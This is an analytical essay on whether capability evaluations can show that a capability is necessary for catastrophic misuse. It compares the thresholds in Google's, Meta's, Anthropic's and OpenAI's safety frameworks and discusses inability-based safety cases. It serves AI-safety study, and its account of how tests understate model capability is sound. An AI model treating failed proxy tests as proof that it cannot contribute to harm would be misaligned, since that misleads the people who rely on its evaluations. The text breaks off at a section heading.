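# Can AI capability evaluations show that a capability is necessary for catastrophic misuse?

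## What it means to call a capability necessary for harm

AI companies test their models before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. A company cannot simply release a model and learn from experience when the possible harm is something like a biological attack, so it tests for abilities that it believes an attacker would need. If it finds that the model lacks them, it treats the risk of release as acceptable. This reasoning assumes that the abilities are necessary, meaning that without them no harm would occur, or at least none to which the model contributed.

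Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, so it excludes accidents and malfunctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task or function that a system can perform, and how competently it does so in specific conditions. A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. Evaluators can seldom test the dangerous act itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. For example, nobody can run an experiment to see whether an amateur with an AI model builds a bioweapon, but evaluators can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject (Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

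A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company says, in its safety framework, that a model needs extra safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published such frameworks by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. For instance, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

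Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a given model than with a counterfactual baseline, which is the set of tools and help the evaluator assumes they would have without the model. An uplift study might give one group the model and another group only the internet, then compare results. The measured uplift depends a good deal on the baseline. OpenAI measures one of its biological thresholds against the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind has used a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic, for one of its thresholds, imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could show large uplift against any of these baselines and hardly any against a rival model released last month.

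### The key and the open window

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome does not occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. A condition can be either one without being the other.

If the only way into a building is through a locked door, the key is necessary for entry. It is not sufficient, since a guard may still turn the key-holder away. If somebody leaves a back window open, the key is no longer necessary, even though the lock and key haven't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) has a similar example, but specifies that the person opens the door "in a normal, non-violent way". Claims about misuse can't rely on that restriction, because people who intend harm have no reason to limit themselves to normal, non-violent methods.

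In the standard logical account, to call C necessary for H is to assert "if H, then C". That sentence is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not C, then not H", and the contrapositive is what makes necessity attractive to anyone who wants to prove safety: show that C is absent and the harm drops out. Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, contrasts this with the way social scientists usually picture causes, as contributions that add up:

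Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + …

Here a shortfall in one factor costs something, but more of another can make up for it. Necessary causes behave more like a product:

Y = X₁ × X₂ × X₃ …

If the factors multiply, the outcome is zero whenever any one of them is zero. Much of the disagreement over misuse is about whether this multiplicative picture or the additive one better describes an attacker. If money, patience or a skilled friend can make up for what a model does not provide, the additive picture is closer to the truth, and lacking the capability makes harm more difficult to cause but does not prevent it.

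Real cases often have exceptions. Dul looks at 342 people who applied to a graduate programme in sociology at Berkeley in 2009. Of the 99 who scored below 620 on a quantitative test, the department admitted one, after a faculty member vouched for that student's quantitative abilities. Dul fairly calls the score a "virtual" necessary condition, and advisers should tell applicants to reach 620. An admissions office can tolerate one exception in 99 cases, but a rule meant to exclude catastrophes can't, because the exception would be a catastrophe.

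### The inference behind a release

Companies do draw the inference in so many words. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk because "it should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the serious scenarios. Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. The harm requires capability C.
2. The model lacks C.
3. So the model cannot contribute to the harm.

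This is an inability argument: it rests safety on what the model cannot do, even with no safeguards in place.

The premise that the model lacks C comes from a test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If it can, the company withholds the release or addresses the risk before proceeding. If it cannot, the evaluators infer that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability, an assumption the paper describes as implicit.

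So there are two inferences, one on top of the other. Write H for the harm and T for passing the test. The argument assumes "if H, then C" and "if C, then T". The model fails the test, so it lacks C, so there is no H. The logic is valid provided that C means the same thing in both places, and usually it does not. In "the harm requires C", C is an ability that somebody involved must have. In "a model with C would pass the test", C is an ability of one particular model. The gap between the two is easy to miss, because people use the same words for both ("the ability to plan such an attack", say). Closing it takes a further claim, and that makes three:

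- The harm requires somebody to have C.
- The harm requires this model to supply C.
- A model with C would pass the test used for C.

Each of these claims could be true while another is false, except that if this model must supply C, then someone or something must have C. Different evidence bears on each claim.

### What would refute each claim

The claim that somebody must have C is about the harm itself, so assessing it requires no facts about any AI model. A single case in which the harm occurred although nobody, human or machine, had C would refute it. Failed attacks don't help to test the claim. As Dul points out, failures are compatible with necessity whether the condition was present or absent, so the informative cases are successes and attempts made without the condition. Because catastrophes are rare, evaluators mostly have to rely on a threat scenario, which describes a route from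 a kind of attacker, through a series of steps, to a specified harm. A credible scenario that reaches the harm without anyone having C counts heavily against the claim.

An evaluator may describe a capability too narrowly for it to be necessary. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, discusses a textbook's list of what a person needs in order to hear music from a Walkman. The list includes good batteries, but a Walkman can also run from a plug-in adapter, so what it needs is a power source. Similarly, an attacker may not need to be able to work out a method, only to have it from some source. This broader condition is more likely to be necessary, but it is much less useful to a company, because the attacker may still get the method elsewhere if the company's model cannot work it out.

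The claim that this model must supply C is much stronger than the claim that an attacker needs C. It is false if the attacker can get C from any other source, such as their own training, a recruited specialist or a rival model. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons illustrates the difference. It concerns models that could replace expertise a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world-leading specialists, and a footnote suggests there are hundreds of them. On that description, the team needs the expertise, but the model isn't the only possible source because those specialists already have it.

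A model without C may therefore still contribute to harm, just not by supplying C. For example, a model that fails a test of specialist design skill might still save a specialist, who already has that skill, months of other work. Conversely, a model that has C may add little danger if C is easy to get elsewhere. What matters here is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is how far a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

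A defender of the release inference can reasonably reply that the company need not claim that nobody could get C elsewhere. It can restrict the claim to novices who have no specialist to call on, for whom the model may well be the only realistic source. The counterfactual baseline then lists the other sources that the evaluator assumes are already available. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) includes a similar idea among its ways to set a threshold, which is to place it above what threat actors can already do. This narrower claim is much more plausible, but it covers fewer people. Showing that a model is useless to novices does not establish whether it would help trained biologists.

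Another way to avoid this problem is to define C as the ability to help a novice significantly, as the Anthropic threshold quoted earlier does. A model without C then cannot help a novice significantly by any route, but only because of how C is defined. Evaluators can measure this ability directly only by giving novices the model and seeing how far they get, so the conclusion that a model lacks C depends entirely on how well the test detects it.

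The claim that a model with C would pass the test is about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something happened from a reason for thinking that it happened. An attacker's skill would be part of why an attack succeeded, while a model's score on a multiple-choice exam is at most a reason for thinking that the model could provide that skill. A model that has C but fails the test would refute the claim, and this can happen in more than one way.

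The proxy task may be the wrong one. Barnett and Thiergart observe that failure at the proxy is informative only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and an unanticipated way to do the dangerous task would break the argument. Inferring that a model is safe to release because it failed the proxy therefore depends on this second claim of necessity as well as the one usually discussed, that the capability is necessary for harm.

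The evaluators may also have failed to get the best out of the model. Their effort to do so, with tools, prompting or further training, is called elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time on one class of tasks. When a project called Naptime put different supporting software around the same model, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several, so the first score had greatly understated what the model could do. The paper concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

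*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. That is sensible, but a margin helps only if someone has an idea of how far the true ability might exceed the measured one, and a jump from 5% to 71% would have exceeded most margins. Barnett and Thiergart themselves offer a better defence. To assess misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do, and evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. In principle, then, the claim about the test could be established for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and the evaluators' advantage largely disappears if the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are leaked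 or publicly released.

### Above and below a threshold

A model crossing a capability threshold is a good reason to add safeguards but a poor basis for forecasting harm. Even if C is necessary for the harm, it need not be sufficient. In the Berkeley figures, only 34 of the 243 applicants who reached the required score got a place. An attack also takes someone who wants to carry it out, materials, practical skill and a failure by others to notice in time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, accepts that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk and that capability thresholds may miss how people will use a system after its release. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

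A model that stays below the threshold is reassuring only if all the relevant claims hold, and moderate doubts about each claim add up. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that somebody must have C. If so, she is 90% sure that the attackers under consideration could get it only from this model. If both are true, she is 90% sure that the test would have found it. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The remaining 27% is the probability that the model's failure on the test does not provide the assurance that the company took from it. This is different from the probability of an attack, which may be very unlikely for other reasons.

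Companies could fairly answer that they claim the risk is acceptable, not that harm is impossible. That requires only that the harm be much less likely without C from this model, which is a weaker claim than strict necessity. The weaker claim is more honest and probably easier to defend, but someone has to estimate how much less likely the harm is and weigh that against its size. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and at that scale even a rare exception could make the risk unacceptable.

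For each capability it tests, a company needs evidence of whether the attackers it has in mind could still cause the harm using a model that failed the test and any other resources they can obtain.

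## What the companies' safety frameworks claim

A company's safety framework describes which attackers the company has in mind and what it thinks they would need from a model. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all rewritten their frameworks as models improved. Google is on version 3.1 and Meta on version 2, both from April 2026. Anthropic's version 3.4, from July 2026, is its ninth since September 2023. None of the companies consistently defines its thresholds in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, although words like "must", "sufficient" and "essential" appear in several places. Readers have to infer from the wording which kind of claim a company is making, and sometimes a single document supports more than one reading.

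The oldest of the current texts is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place a model at the highest cybersecurity threshold. In May 2026 the company had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law. Its biological thresholds are almost word for word those of the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*.

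### Capabilities a model must possess

Google comes closest to asserting a necessary condition. It sets its critical capability levels by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm, and defines them as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause such harm. The claim covers only harm that comes through a model, so a model that contributed to severe harm without the listed capabilities would count against it, but an attack that used no AI would not.

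The definition covers only the main foreseeable paths, and there is a further difficulty with "minimal". Suppose a model could contribute to an attack in two ways. One takes capabilities a and b, the other a and c. Each pair is minimal, because removing either member closes that path. But b is not necessary for the harm, since a model with a and c can do without it. What the harm requires is

a and (b or c).

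A company that has thought of only the first path will test for b, find it missing, and release a model that can still contribute to catastrophic misuse through the second path.

Google avoids some of this problem by defining its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) level by its effect. A model reaches that level when it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios. By definition, then, a model below the level adds no severe expected harm in those scenarios, so the necessity is built into the definition, as it was for Anthropic's threshold of being able to "significantly help" a novice. It remains uncertain whether the test can detect such uplift and whether the scenarios, which the framework does not describe, are the right ones.

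The levels for other kinds of misuse sound more like sufficient conditions. For cyberattacks, the model has to provide "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale. For manipulation, it needs capabilities "sufficient" to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. A capability that is sufficient for harm is also necessary only if nothing less would be enough and no other combination could replace it. Google asserts with the word "minimal" that nothing less would be enough, but this doesn't establish that there is no alternative combination.

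In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then identifies threat scenarios that are "potentially sufficient" to produce them and lists the "enabling capabilities" behind each scenario, which a glossary defines as "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". So the capability is necessary for the scenario, and the scenario may be sufficient for the outcome, but Meta does not claim that the scenario is necessary for the outcome. If a model lacks an enabling capability, that rules out one scenario, but it rules out the outcome only if every other scenario leading to it is also ruled out. Meta concedes in a footnote that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios".

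"Essential" is also a strong word for the capabilities on Meta's lists. For small groups of people with low or moderate skill, the examples include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarise technical material for a non-expert. An attacker may well need the knowledge, but could get it from a person or another model. Practically every current chatbot can summarise technical material, so that ability does not help separate dangerous models from safe ones. Meta withholds the full lists while it works out how to balance transparency and security, which is a reasonable precaution but prevents outsiders from checking whether the unpublished capabilities are essential.

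### Thresholds for smaller harms

Version 3.1 of Google's framework adds tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the tracked level when it gives the same low to medium resourced actors enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Tracked levels mark a risk of lesser harm, unlike Google's alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below the critical levels to warn that a model is getting close to them.

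The change matters because version 3.1 lets Google accept a model on grounds of inability only if the model has reached neither a tracked level nor a critical one. A model that reaches the tracked CBRN level but not the critical one now needs safeguards, and Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. The model does not need a safety case, the formal argument that Google requires at the critical level.

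By adding the lower level, Google also admits that a model without the "minimal set" can still contribute to attacks, though not to severe ones. This makes the necessity claim more believable, since it now applies to a narrower range of harm. However, Google has introduced tracked levels only for CBRN weapons and for risks from misaligned models and automated AI research. Cyberattacks and manipulation still have a single level, and a model below it is acceptable without any of these steps.

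OpenAI has a related problem, because it applies one threshold to harms of very different sizes. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The companion document includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Both use the same threshold for helping novices. Even if an attacker who wants to kill thousands needs that much help, one who wants to kill 50 might need less. A model can also fall below the threshold and still give experts "minor uplift", which could be all the help an expert needs for the smaller attack.

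### Essential factors and material factors

The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, had a stricter test for whether a model was dangerous. According to the change log, its main standard was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Version 2 replaced this with whether the model could "substantially contribute to" one. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a substantially contributing model as "a material factor".

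The old standard comes close to requiring that the model be necessary for the harm. A model that doubled an attacker's chance of success would not meet it if the attacker could have succeeded without the model. That model would probably meet the new standard, though Meta does not say how large a contribution must be to count as material.

In the same revision, Meta relaxed its rules for models that meet the standard. The instruction for a model at the high threshold used to be "Do not release", but Meta may now deploy such a model with mitigations. At the critical threshold, the instruction changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Relaxing the rules makes some sense because the new standard covers more models, and it would be hard to ban them all. Whether the new framework is stricter overall depends on how well the mitigations work.

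Meta kept the phrase "uniquely enable" in version 2 of its framework, under which a model can reach the critical threshold in either of two ways. One is that deploying the model could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. The other is that continued development, even without deployment, would contribute substantially to a threat scenario.

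Contribution is now the usual standard in the other frameworks too. Google's rule for accepting risk refers to the capabilities needed to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers significant help, and OpenAI's covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance". None of the companies puts a number on "substantially", "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic does say that once a model crosses its lower threshold, a developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This claim is about probabilities and fits the additive picture of causes better than the multiplicative one.

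Changing the standard from necessity to material contribution makes it easier to conclude that a model is dangerous and harder to conclude that it is safe. An evaluator can show that a model is not essential by finding one other way to do what it does, but to show that it makes no material contribution, they have to consider every way it might help, including by saving time, catching mistakes or keeping a discouraged attacker going. A test of one or two key capabilities is therefore much weaker evidence that a model makes no material contribution than that it is not essential.

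### Enough to finish the job

Some thresholds describe an attacker who could succeed with the model, which is closer to a claim of sufficiency than of necessity. The clearest example is Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic calls "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. Anthropic restates this as a well-resourced team being able to use the model to go from design to deployment without recruiting a specialist. A footnote gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of leading universities.

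This combines two claims. The team needs the expertise from somewhere, so expertise is a necessary condition. The team, its money and the model are together enough to complete the weapon, so the model is the last part of a sufficient condition. Anthropic joins the two descriptions with "that is", but they are equivalent only if the team can manage everything else. A primary barrier need not be the only one, so a model could replace the specialist's knowledge while the team still failed for lack of, say, practical skill. That model would meet the first description but not the second, so evaluators who use the second would clear more models.

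OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons contains a similar ambiguity. The model has to give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that "enables them to create" known threats. Suppose novices would succeed 1% of the time with those tools and 10% of the time with the model. The model has certainly contributed, but nine novices in ten still fail, so an evaluator could reasonably deny that it enables novices to create the threat. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI describes High capabilities more broadly, as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which would cover this model.

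A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to the right equipment, carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. In any of the frameworks, the second alternative comes closest to describing a model that is sufficient for catastrophic misuse on its own, though somebody would still need to provide the equipment and materials.

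### "Net new" and the baselines

A company has to decide which harms its framework covers before it sets any threshold. Meta and OpenAI both require a harm to be "net new", and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. Meta counts an outcome as net new if nobody can currently bring it about, as described, using existing tools and resources without general-purpose AI. OpenAI's definition refers to "frontier AI" instead of "general-purpose AI" and gives 2021 as an example cutoff date for which tools count as existing.

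This is the plainest statement in any of the frameworks that AI is necessary for an outcome. The words "as described" weaken it considerably, because both companies let the description include the scale of the harm, the kind of attacker and the cost. A state laboratory may be able to make a weapon without AI, but a novice making the same weapon for a few thousand dollars could still be a net new outcome. A harm qualifies more easily if the description specifies a less skilled attacker or a smaller budget. This is a sensible way to identify what AI might change, but it does not show that AI is necessary for an attack of that kind to kill anyone.

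Even where the claim is true, it is about AI as a whole, so a harm can be net new without any single model uniquely enabling it.

OpenAI's other four criteria are that the harm be plausible, severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's four criteria are similar but leave out measurability. OpenAI's measurability requirement is practical, but it means that even a very dangerous harm can fall outside the main thresholds because nobody has a good test for the capabilities involved. OpenAI puts such harms in a separate group for further research.

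OpenAI's High threshold also refers to 2021, using "unlimited access" to the tools of that year as its baseline, which excludes the current generation of chatbots. Because this baseline is fixed, a model that once gave novices meaningful help will still count as doing so years later, whatever other tools have become available. Google's baseline, which excludes generative AI, has much the same effect, but it has no date, so improvements in ordinary software and search could raise it. Anthropic gives a 2023 baseline only as an example, and only for its specialist threshold. It gives none for its threshold on helping people with basic training.

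Meta uses two baselines that can give different results. The baseline for its net new test is a world without general-purpose AI. But its glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If five models were released one after another, each slightly better than the last, each might show so little uplift over its predecessor that an uplift study would find no material contribution, even if the fifth was far more helpful than anything available without AI. The series could make the harm possible without any one release appearing responsible.

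The table compares the chemical and biological thresholds. For Google these also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Necessary in the general definition, contributory in the wording of the level |
| Google, tracked level | The same | No generative AI | Contributory, to a lesser harm |
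| Meta, high | Small groups with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | No general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes; existing AI models allowed in uplift studies | Contributory |
| Meta, critical | The same | The same | Contributory during development; necessary where the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | None given | Contributory |
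| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with ample money and scientific training | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | Sufficient together with the team's resources; expertise treated as necessary |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Contributory, or sufficient if "enables" means that novices succeed |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or anyone with a model that needs no human help | None given | Sufficient, given equipment and materials |

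The frameworks differ in the attackers they assume at least as much as in the baselines they use. A model that is useless to novices but saves a trained team a year of work could stay below OpenAI's High threshold while crossing Meta's. It might also stay below Google's critical level if the team had more than medium resources. Knowing that a model is below one company's threshold therefore tells us little about whether it is below another's.

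### When a model falls short

A threshold defined by a capability that would contribute to catastrophic misuse, or be sufficient for it, does not by itself imply that a model below the threshold is safe. To draw that conclusion, a company also needs a rule about what to do with models below the threshold. These rules depend, more than any other part of the frameworks, on the capability being necessary for catastrophic misuse.

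Google states its rule explicitly in the earlier quotation about capabilities "required to substantially contribute". Meta similarly considers a model "safe for broad deployment" without specific mitigations for threat scenarios if it shows relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any of those scenarios. OpenAI leaves more to judgement. When a model scores below the preset thresholds on OpenAI's automated tests, an internal committee "may conclude" that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

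In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, until then, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. It added that it would soon be unable to rely on those limitations alone, because it expected its models to become capable of creating meaningful risks.

Anthropic's current policy has no comparable rule for models below a threshold. The thresholds appear in a set of recommendations for the whole industry, alongside the protections Anthropic thinks each one calls for and what it plans to do itself. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that must assess the remaining risk from each kind of threat and discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds. A missing capability can be part of the report's argument, but the policy does not say that it is sufficient. Because of this flexibility, outsiders cannot tell in advance what would count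 as a good enough argument. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Meta's rule for cyberattacks is the most concrete. Meta first tests a model on simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta concludes that it does not exceed the moderate threshold and does not require harder tests. This assumes that a model that can run a complex attack can also solve simple challenges, which is plausible because the simple tasks seem to require skills that the complex ones also need. But 75% is a high cutoff for evidence of inability, because a model that solves 74% of the challenges can do most of them, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

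OpenAI explains in its companion document that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that the model has reached it. Passing means succeeding at the task, so OpenAI treats success as necessary for the capability but not sufficient. In the same section, however, it says that a single round of testing gives "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may be able to do. If so, failing a test does not rule out the capability unless the safety margin is wide or there is other evidence. OpenAI therefore adds safety margins and consults experts, but the document does not say how wide the margins are.

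In deciding on a release, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also allow themselves to consider which similar models are already available elsewhere.

### Why these prerequisites?

The frameworks give few reasons to believe that attackers need the capabilities in question. Anthropic says that scarce expertise is the primary barrier to novel weapons but does not argue for this in the policy. Google attributes its levels to "ongoing analysis" and says that people with low to medium resources would probably gain the most from a model. That is a reason for concern about those people, but it does not suggest that any particular capability is necessary. Meta and OpenAI refer to workshops and consultations with experts, and Meta describes threat modelling for chemical and biological weapons as "intrinsically difficult".

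Meta and OpenAI give their best explanation for nuclear weapons, a threat for which neither has set a full threshold. Meta argues that access to materials, rather than the expert information a model could provide, is the strong bottleneck. OpenAI says that basic design information is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, and there are physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. Both companies still treat nuclear weapons as a subject for further research, in OpenAI's case partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

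This is a good argument from necessity, because it identifies something that an attacker must have and that a chatbot cannot supply. It is unclear how far the argument applies to biology, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Meta says it may take access to restricted materials and laboratories into account, but the example capabilities it lists for biological and chemical weapons are nearly all forms of knowledge. OpenAI's definition of the category is broader and includes help with developing skills and with laboratory work. Neither company explains in its framework why the bottleneck should be knowledge in biology but materials in the other case. There may be good reasons, such as biological materials being easier to obtain, but the companies would have to give evidence for them.

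The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the related point that information alone may not be sufficient. A model that answers every technical question correctly might still leave a novice unable to carry out an attack, so high scores on knowledge tests may overstate the danger. It doesn't follow that information is unnecessary, or that a model is harmless if it provides only information. Someone who already has the materials and laboratory skill may need only the information.

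## Arguments from threat scenarios and failed tests

To justify its thresholds, a company can write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that a safety case for an AI model has to explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough, as well as show that the developer followed its own framework. They also argue that reviewers should presume the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Critics in other industries complain that safety cases create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

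### From a list of attacks to a failed test

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument for a safety case. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The inability argument is the simplest, but it makes a broad claim: the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it for anyone to download and modify. It has six steps:

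1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the strategies that people or the AI system itself could use to cause the harm.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies either.
3. The system fails these tasks, even after evaluators fine-tune it (train it further) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the tasks.
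5. The system will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough, compared with real attackers, at finding strategies.

Evaluators can directly observe the failure in the third step. The rest of the argument relies on judgements about things they did not test, such as attacks nobody thought of or future versions of the model.

In one of the paper's examples, terrorists try to develop a bioweapon by asking a chatbot for detailed instructions. The proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of related questions. Failure on this task is reassuring only if a chatbot that scores below 50% would be of no use to the terrorists. That seems doubtful, because a chatbot that scores 45% might well answer the questions they are stuck on, and they do not need help with the parts they already understand.

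The paper also defines an AI system as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. Suppose an attacker would have a 60% chance of success without the system and a 90% chance with it. The system cuts the attacker's chance of failure by three quarters, but under this definition it would not cause the catastrophe, because the attack was already likely to succeed. A safety case that uses this definition could therefore succeed for a model that materially contributes to an attack, and material contribution is the standard most of the companies' frameworks now use.

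The fifth step limits how long the argument holds. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it did not know when evaluators tested it. A developer that keeps control of the model's weights can test it again and withdraw it if necessary, but a developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw it. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing an expiry condition into the safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

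Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as systems improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, so an accurate test could not show that it lacks them. OpenAI has already treated a model as having reached a cybersecurity threshold, so it can no longer argue that the model lacks the capabilities that threshold describes.

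### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. They break the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. At each split, they add a "side-claim" that states what must be true for the smaller claims to establish the larger one. They also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

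The template starts from threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, the model helps someone with some technical background but no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice. To test the claim, evaluators give the model two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them, and compare its scores with those expected of people in each tier.

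Developers cannot test every scenario, so under the template they should test at least the "easiest" ones, those requiring the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that cannot enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable an advanced one. This holds if advanced attacks require everything that basic attacks do. But a model might be bad at guiding a beginner through a whole attack and still be very good at one specialised task that an expert would like to delegate. Tasks that are easy for people may also be hard for models, and vice versa. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems may have radically different abilities from humans because they learn differently, and suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might identify biological threats that people miss. An evaluator who ranks scenarios by how hard people find them could easily overlook such a model.

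The choice of tiers also limits what counts as uplift. A model could let a non-expert attack a hundred targets in the time one attack used to take, without raising that person to a higher tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the scale and frequency of attacks to future work.

Their treatment of completeness is ingenious but achieves less than it seems to. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and claim that the two categories together cover every possible attack. This is true by definition, since "novel" just means "not conventional". But the novel category includes every attack that nobody has foreseen, and the template has no capability test for it. Instead, the template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. So for the attacks that are hardest to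 predict, the developer is no longer making an inability argument. The paper lists the defeaters: the harm may happen before anyone reacts, nobody can recall a model with published weights, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring is a poor substitute for ruling out a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

Even for conventional attacks, the developer has to justify its list of scenarios by citing earlier research or asking outside experts. This justification can fail because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list may leave out methods already in use.

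The template's main necessity claim is that the proxy tasks are adequate, meaning that if a model fails either set of challenges, the scenario is of no concern. This makes sense if the attacker depends on the model both to find a weakness and to exploit it. But an attacker who can get one of these elsewhere needs only the other from the model, and a model that fails one set of challenges might pass the other.

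To support the adequacy claim, developers can ask experts how each tier of attacker would do on the tasks, or run experiments with real people. But participants may be less determined than real attackers, and evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks on which the model does badly, since poor results make the model easier to release. The template also includes a side-claim that the adequacy of the proxies depends only on which tasks the developer chooses and where it sets the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this without evidence.

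### The routes that nobody lists

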